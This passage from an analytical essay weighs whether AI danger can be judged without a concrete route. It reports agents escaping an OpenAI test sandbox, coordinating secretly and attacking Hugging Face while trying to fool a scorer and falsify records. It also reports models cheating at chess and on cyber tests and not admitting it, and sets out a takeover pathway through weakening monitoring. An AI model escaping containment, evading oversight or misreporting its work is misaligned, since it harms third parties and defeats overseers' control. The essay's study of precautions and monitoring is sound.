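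Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to AI in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on their book's website. They argue that the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to predict what it will do, but the easier it is to predict that it will achieve its aims. To conclude that people would be harmed, they also need a premise about those aims. A review in Lawfare quotes the book's claim that a mind trained to succeed "is being trained to want", and reports that Yudkowsky and Soares expect companies to struggle to control what it wants.

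One reader of Yudkowsky's essay noted that we trust Kasparov to win because of his record against other masters. No AI has a record of defeating humanity, so a critic can accept the argument about chess and still doubt that an AI would be strong enough to win.

Ability can also fail to make up for a lack of resources. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, played Stockfish, a program far stronger than any person. The two ratings differ by about 2,449 points, so with equal pieces the standard formula gives the blogger a chance of

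$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{2449/400}} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}300{,}000}.$$

When Stockfish started without its queen, a blogger won nine games out of ten. Without two bishops, Stockfish lost about half its games, and without a rook, only about one in fifty. In a conflict with an AI, people would start with nearly all the world's weapons and power stations.

But titotal concedes that the experiment can't show how large an advantage people would need, and that the real world allows secrets, betrayals and new technology, which favour the more intelligent side. Readers added that a clever AI would hide the conflict until it was sure of winning. It also wouldn't have to play by the rules. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) reports a study in which some AI models that were losing to Stockfish cheated by getting help from Stockfish.

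No amount of intelligence can overcome some obstacles. AI Impacts calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, so an initial error the width of an atom has become a couple of centimetres, and nobody can predict the path any further. Yet a good player can keep the ball in play by reacting to it. Chaos therefore rules out plans that must be right from the start, but a plan can still work if the planner can correct it along the way.

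People may also have defences that nobody has thought of yet, some of which may use other AI systems. These don't simply cancel out unknown attacks, because an attacker needs only one route that the defences leave open. But a general defence, such as cutting the power, can block many routes at once, including unknown ones.

### The demand for a concrete route

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives too little evidence for the claim in its title. They run an AI company, so they have an interest in the answer, but their complaint is fair against anyone who treats an AI's bad behaviour as proof of danger and its good behaviour as proof that it is waiting for a chance to do harm.

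A good test result and a bad one can't both raise the probability that a system is dangerous, because the probability before the test is an average of the probabilities after each result. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous system would misbehave in half of all tests and a safe one in a tenth. Misbehaviour then raises the chance of danger to 36 per cent, and good behaviour lowers it to about 6 per cent. Someone who is certain that a dangerous system would behave perfectly under test can't cite misbehaviour as evidence of danger.

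Sceptics can make their own view just as hard to refute. Häggström (2017) describes a seminar where two critics treated superintelligence as unattainable until somebody builds one, just as "all swans are white" stands until somebody finds a black swan. They dismissed all other evidence as "mere logical possibility". Häggström considers this a crude misuse of Karl Popper, the philosopher who argued that scientific claims must be open to refutation. It is also a poor way to handle a danger, because the critics could be proved wrong only once a superintelligence existed.

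A rule that ignores every danger without a known route would have cleared nuclear energy in 1933, when Szilard had the idea of a chain reaction but no element that would sustain one. The same rule would also have saved people from worrying about many things that never happened. The lack of a route is therefore evidence against a danger, but it may be weak. If half of all real dangers have no known route beforehand, and nine-tenths of imaginary ones have none, the lack of a route multiplies the odds against a danger by only $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$. (These figures are invented too.)

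### The break-in at Hugging Face

The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were not superintelligent, so the incident is only a partial test of the argument. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the "flag". Tens of thousands of agents worked in sandboxes, which are virtual computers, with no direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) called this a "highly isolated environment", but the agents could install software through an internal service called Artifactory.

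OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, some of which were impossible. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), agents stuck on such tasks found they could leave one another messages in Artifactory. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, then used exposed passwords and other unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers.

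Some people had predicted this in general terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* judged that agents inside leading AI companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not make them hard to remove. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that test results had already shown that models were capable of this kind of attack, though the details would have been hard to predict. Epoch AI wrote this the day after OpenAI disclosed its role, but many of the cited results are older.

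OpenAI also had a much more specific warning. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May a team saw an agent using a message board and agents getting on to the internet. When Artifactory broke down in early July, the people in charge of the response did not know what those signs meant. They repaired the service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board.

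OpenAI had tested and approved the sandbox. Its security staff could not have named this escape route if somebody had asked them for one in June, because it depended on flaws they didn't know existed. Hugging Face's chief executive called it "quite mind-blowing" that the agents had done all this by themselves, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*. Even Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, was wrong about a good deal at first. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she writes that she had expected a few separate escapes by agents looking for answers. She had not expected agents to risk failing their own tasks to help the group, or to research ways of falsifying their own records.

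The break-in therefore supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that people can foresee an escape without foreseeing how it will happen. It gives less support to their claim that a capable AI will reach its goal. The agents had already worked out how to produce every flag, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got each one. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how to fool this check, which OpenAI had never built, so the work gained them nothing. They also got in each other's way, some refused to take part, and Hugging Face detected and stopped them. A superintelligence might make none of these mistakes, but the incident can't show whether it would.

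OpenAI also found that a precaution could have worked without anyone knowing the route. It already had a system that checks agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate with hindsight, but the system looks for suspicious intentions, so staff don't have to know in advance which flaw an agent will use.

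Cotra wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". No one can check this, because there is no agreed scale. A reader asked what the mechanism would be and suggested several, from superhuman nanotechnology (Drexler and Smalley argued over whether anything like it could work) to a sudden coup by robots. Cotra then explained that she thinks agents might hide inside an AI company, recruit its newer models, weaken its monitoring and gradually take control. She expects them to be capable of the first step, a lasting hidden deployment, in about six months, or by the end of February 2027. Asking for a mechanism produced a claim that others can test, although it did not settle whether she was right.

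### Resilience and restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should prepare for harm from AI in general rather than restrict AI to prevent a speculative catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call a risk speculative if the true risk may be zero and further research could settle the matter. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It would either hit or miss, and more measurements could show which. They consider catastrophe from an AI with the wrong goals speculative in the same sense.

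They favour resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it, because it helps whichever view of AI is right. Examples are early warning systems, better screening of DNA orders, and help for hospitals and power companies to find flaws in their software. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they argue that limiting who can have powerful AI is costly and fragile. Countries could control nuclear weapons partly because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, but AI has no equivalent, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. They also note that the American government once restricted encryption software to stop criminals using it, though encryption later made online banking possible. They admit that governments have done little to build resilience, which weakens their case for relying on it.

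The Hugging Face break-in gives them some support. Hugging Face's own defences stopped the attack, and Axios reports that the company had to analyse it with a downloadable Chinese model because the safeguards on American models interfered. But the break-in also weakens one of their arguments. They expect a system that pursues its instructions recklessly to fail early tests, long before anyone gives it important work, yet OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test.

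AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to labelling some risks "speculative" and then giving them low priority. The asteroid example shows why the objection is fair. Until the new measurements came in, 2 per cent was the right figure to plan with, even though whether the asteroid would hit was already settled. But Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction does affect whether to act at once or find out more first.

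### When a precaution is worth its cost

Suppose that a loss of size $L$ has probability $p$, and that a precaution costing $C$ would prevent a fraction $r$ of it. On average the precaution saves $prL$, so it is worth taking if

$$p > \frac{C}{rL}.$$

A precaution that costs £5 million and halves a loss of £1,000 million is worth taking if the loss is more than 1 per cent likely, since $5/(0.5 \times 1{,}000) = 0.01$.

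An expert's denial can leave a 1.3 per cent chance that a capability is feasible, or a 9.5 per cent chance if she often denies feasible things. If the loss is certain to follow once the capability is feasible, the precaution saves 6.5 on average in the first case and 47.5 in the second. Both are more than 5, so anyone deciding whether to take it can ignore the disagreement. With costlier precautions the difference starts to matter:

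| Cost of halving a loss of 1,000 | Worth taking above | At 1.3% | At 9.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | yes | yes |
| 20 | 4% | no | yes |
| 60 | 12% | no | no |

The two figures lead to different decisions only if the precaution costs between 6.5 and 47.5, so improving the estimate is worth the time only in that range.

If a feasible capability would lead to the loss only one time in five, the chances of loss fall to 0.26 and 1.9 per cent, and even the precaution that costs 5 is worth taking only at the higher figure. People who agree on the probability, as Szilard and Fermi may have done, can still disagree about what a precaution would cost and how much it would help.

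Not knowing the mechanism makes $r$ uncertain as well as $p$. Suppose a precaution halves the danger from known routes and does nothing about the others, and known routes account for a fifth of the total danger. The precaution then prevents a tenth of the expected loss instead of half, and the threshold rises from 1 to 5 per cent. Sceptics can therefore reasonably demand a route when somebody proposes a precaution that works against only one. That demand is a weaker objection to monitoring, backups or a reliable way to shut a system down, which can also work against routes nobody has identified.

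The cost of a precaution includes the harm it might cause. If a restriction costs 5 and has a 1 per cent chance of causing a separate loss of 1,000, its expected cost is 15, and the threshold is 3 per cent.

When research can settle the question in time, it may be better to do it before acting. Suppose there is a 2 per cent risk of losing 1,000, and a precaution costing 50 would halve the loss. Taking the precaution immediately would save only 10 on average, which is less than it costs. If a test could first show whether the loss was coming, people would pay the 50 only when necessary. The average gain would be $0.02 \times (500 - 50) = 9$, so the test would be worth up to 9. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's call for more research, provided it can be finished before the danger arrives.

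Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations of this kind for AI. They argue that no class of past events and no precise model supports the probabilities, and that forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel illustrates the problem. Its median expert put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08 per cent if AI progresses slowly and 1 per cent if it progresses rapidly. By 2100 the figures are 2 and 10 per cent. If the threshold is 1 per cent, the estimates for 2030 are below or exactly at it, while both estimates for 2100 are above it.

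But anyone who decides against a precaution has also judged the probability, even if they don't state a number. When the probability is so uncertain, it is best to start with what Narayanan and Kapoor call "no regret" policies. If repairing a hospital's software would pay for itself by stopping ordinary criminals, then $C$ is zero, and people don't have to agree on the chance of an AI catastrophe.

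### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

The rule gives strange results when the loss is enormous. If the loss is a trillion instead of 1,000, halving it at a cost of 5 is worthwhile at any probability above one in a hundred billion. Anyone could then justify almost any demand by describing a large enough disaster. Some people count extinction as a nearly unlimited loss because it would prevent all future lives. If a loss is infinite, any chance of reducing it justifies any finite cost, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that calculations with infinite losses tend to end in absurdity.

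This objection doesn't apply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who think the disaster is likely, or to someone who accepts the panel's 1 or 10 per cent. It is a good objection to an argument that depends on a probability of one in a hundred billion, because nobody can tell that probability from one a thousand times smaller. A precaution against so unlikely a disaster may also be just as likely to cause it as to prevent it, as with the dropped pencil, in which case the two chances cancel.

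People can sensibly ignore probabilities too small for any evidence to support, but they should add up related risks before discarding them. A hundred independent risks of 0.1 per cent each give a nearly 10 per cent chance that at least one will happen, and a single precaution may reduce them all.

### Making a denial testable

"The model cannot get out of its sandbox" is too vague to test. CSIS recommends that a test specify the harmful outcome, who is trying to bring it about, what they already have, and which obstacle the AI might remove. A better denial would be "With its safeguards off, this model will not reach the internet from this sandbox in 1,000 attempts of 24 hours each, made before July 2027."

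Even a test with no escapes would have limits. If none of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds, we can be 95 per cent confident that the escape rate is below about 0.3 per cent. Among 20,000 agents, that could still mean up to about 60 escapes. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 20,000 would take about 60,000 attempts without an escape. The calculation also assumes that agents work alone, so the test should include groups that can communicate.

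Forecasters should record their estimates before the results are known, and define the event strictly enough to settle arguments about whether it happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models, and the question covered only initial releases. With a looser definition, both sides could have claimed to be right.

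The date should also be early enough to be useful. The panel's median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and an even chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2035. Together these imply about a 31 per cent chance by 2035, a forecast people can check 15 years sooner than the one for 2050.

Testers should also commit to publishing the result, whatever it is. METR let companies withdraw silently from its 2026 assessment until they approved any private information for publication. METR may have had to allow this to get access, but if companies with bad results can leave unnoticed, the published results will look too reassuring.

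A test must also bring out everything the model can do. CSIS notes that performance depends heavily on the model's instructions, tools and time. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. An expert who tested only that version could honestly have reported almost no break-ins. OpenAI sensibly reduced the safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but such a test needs much stronger containment than OpenAI provided.

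Testers also have to check how a model got its score. Axios reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 per cent of AISI's cybersecurity test runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent, and that the models often failed to admit it afterwards. Such checks take time, but one outside evaluator said the testing period before release had shrunk from about five weeks to as little as five days.

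Finally, the precautions should change with the results. After the break-in, OpenAI began requiring monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For its more powerful Astra models, the rule covers all tool use. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These rules become stricter as models become more capable, without anyone having to predict what the models will do.

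A precaution can also expire after a good result, which would partly address Narayanan and Kapoor's worry that restrictions only ever grow. A restriction that costs 5 a year costs 50 over a decade. If it halves a loss of 1,000, it is worthwhile only if the chance of that loss during the decade is above 10 per cent. If the restriction ends after a year unless a model fails a specified test, people can accept it at a much lower probability of loss, and an expert who is confident in her denial has a reason to help design the test.
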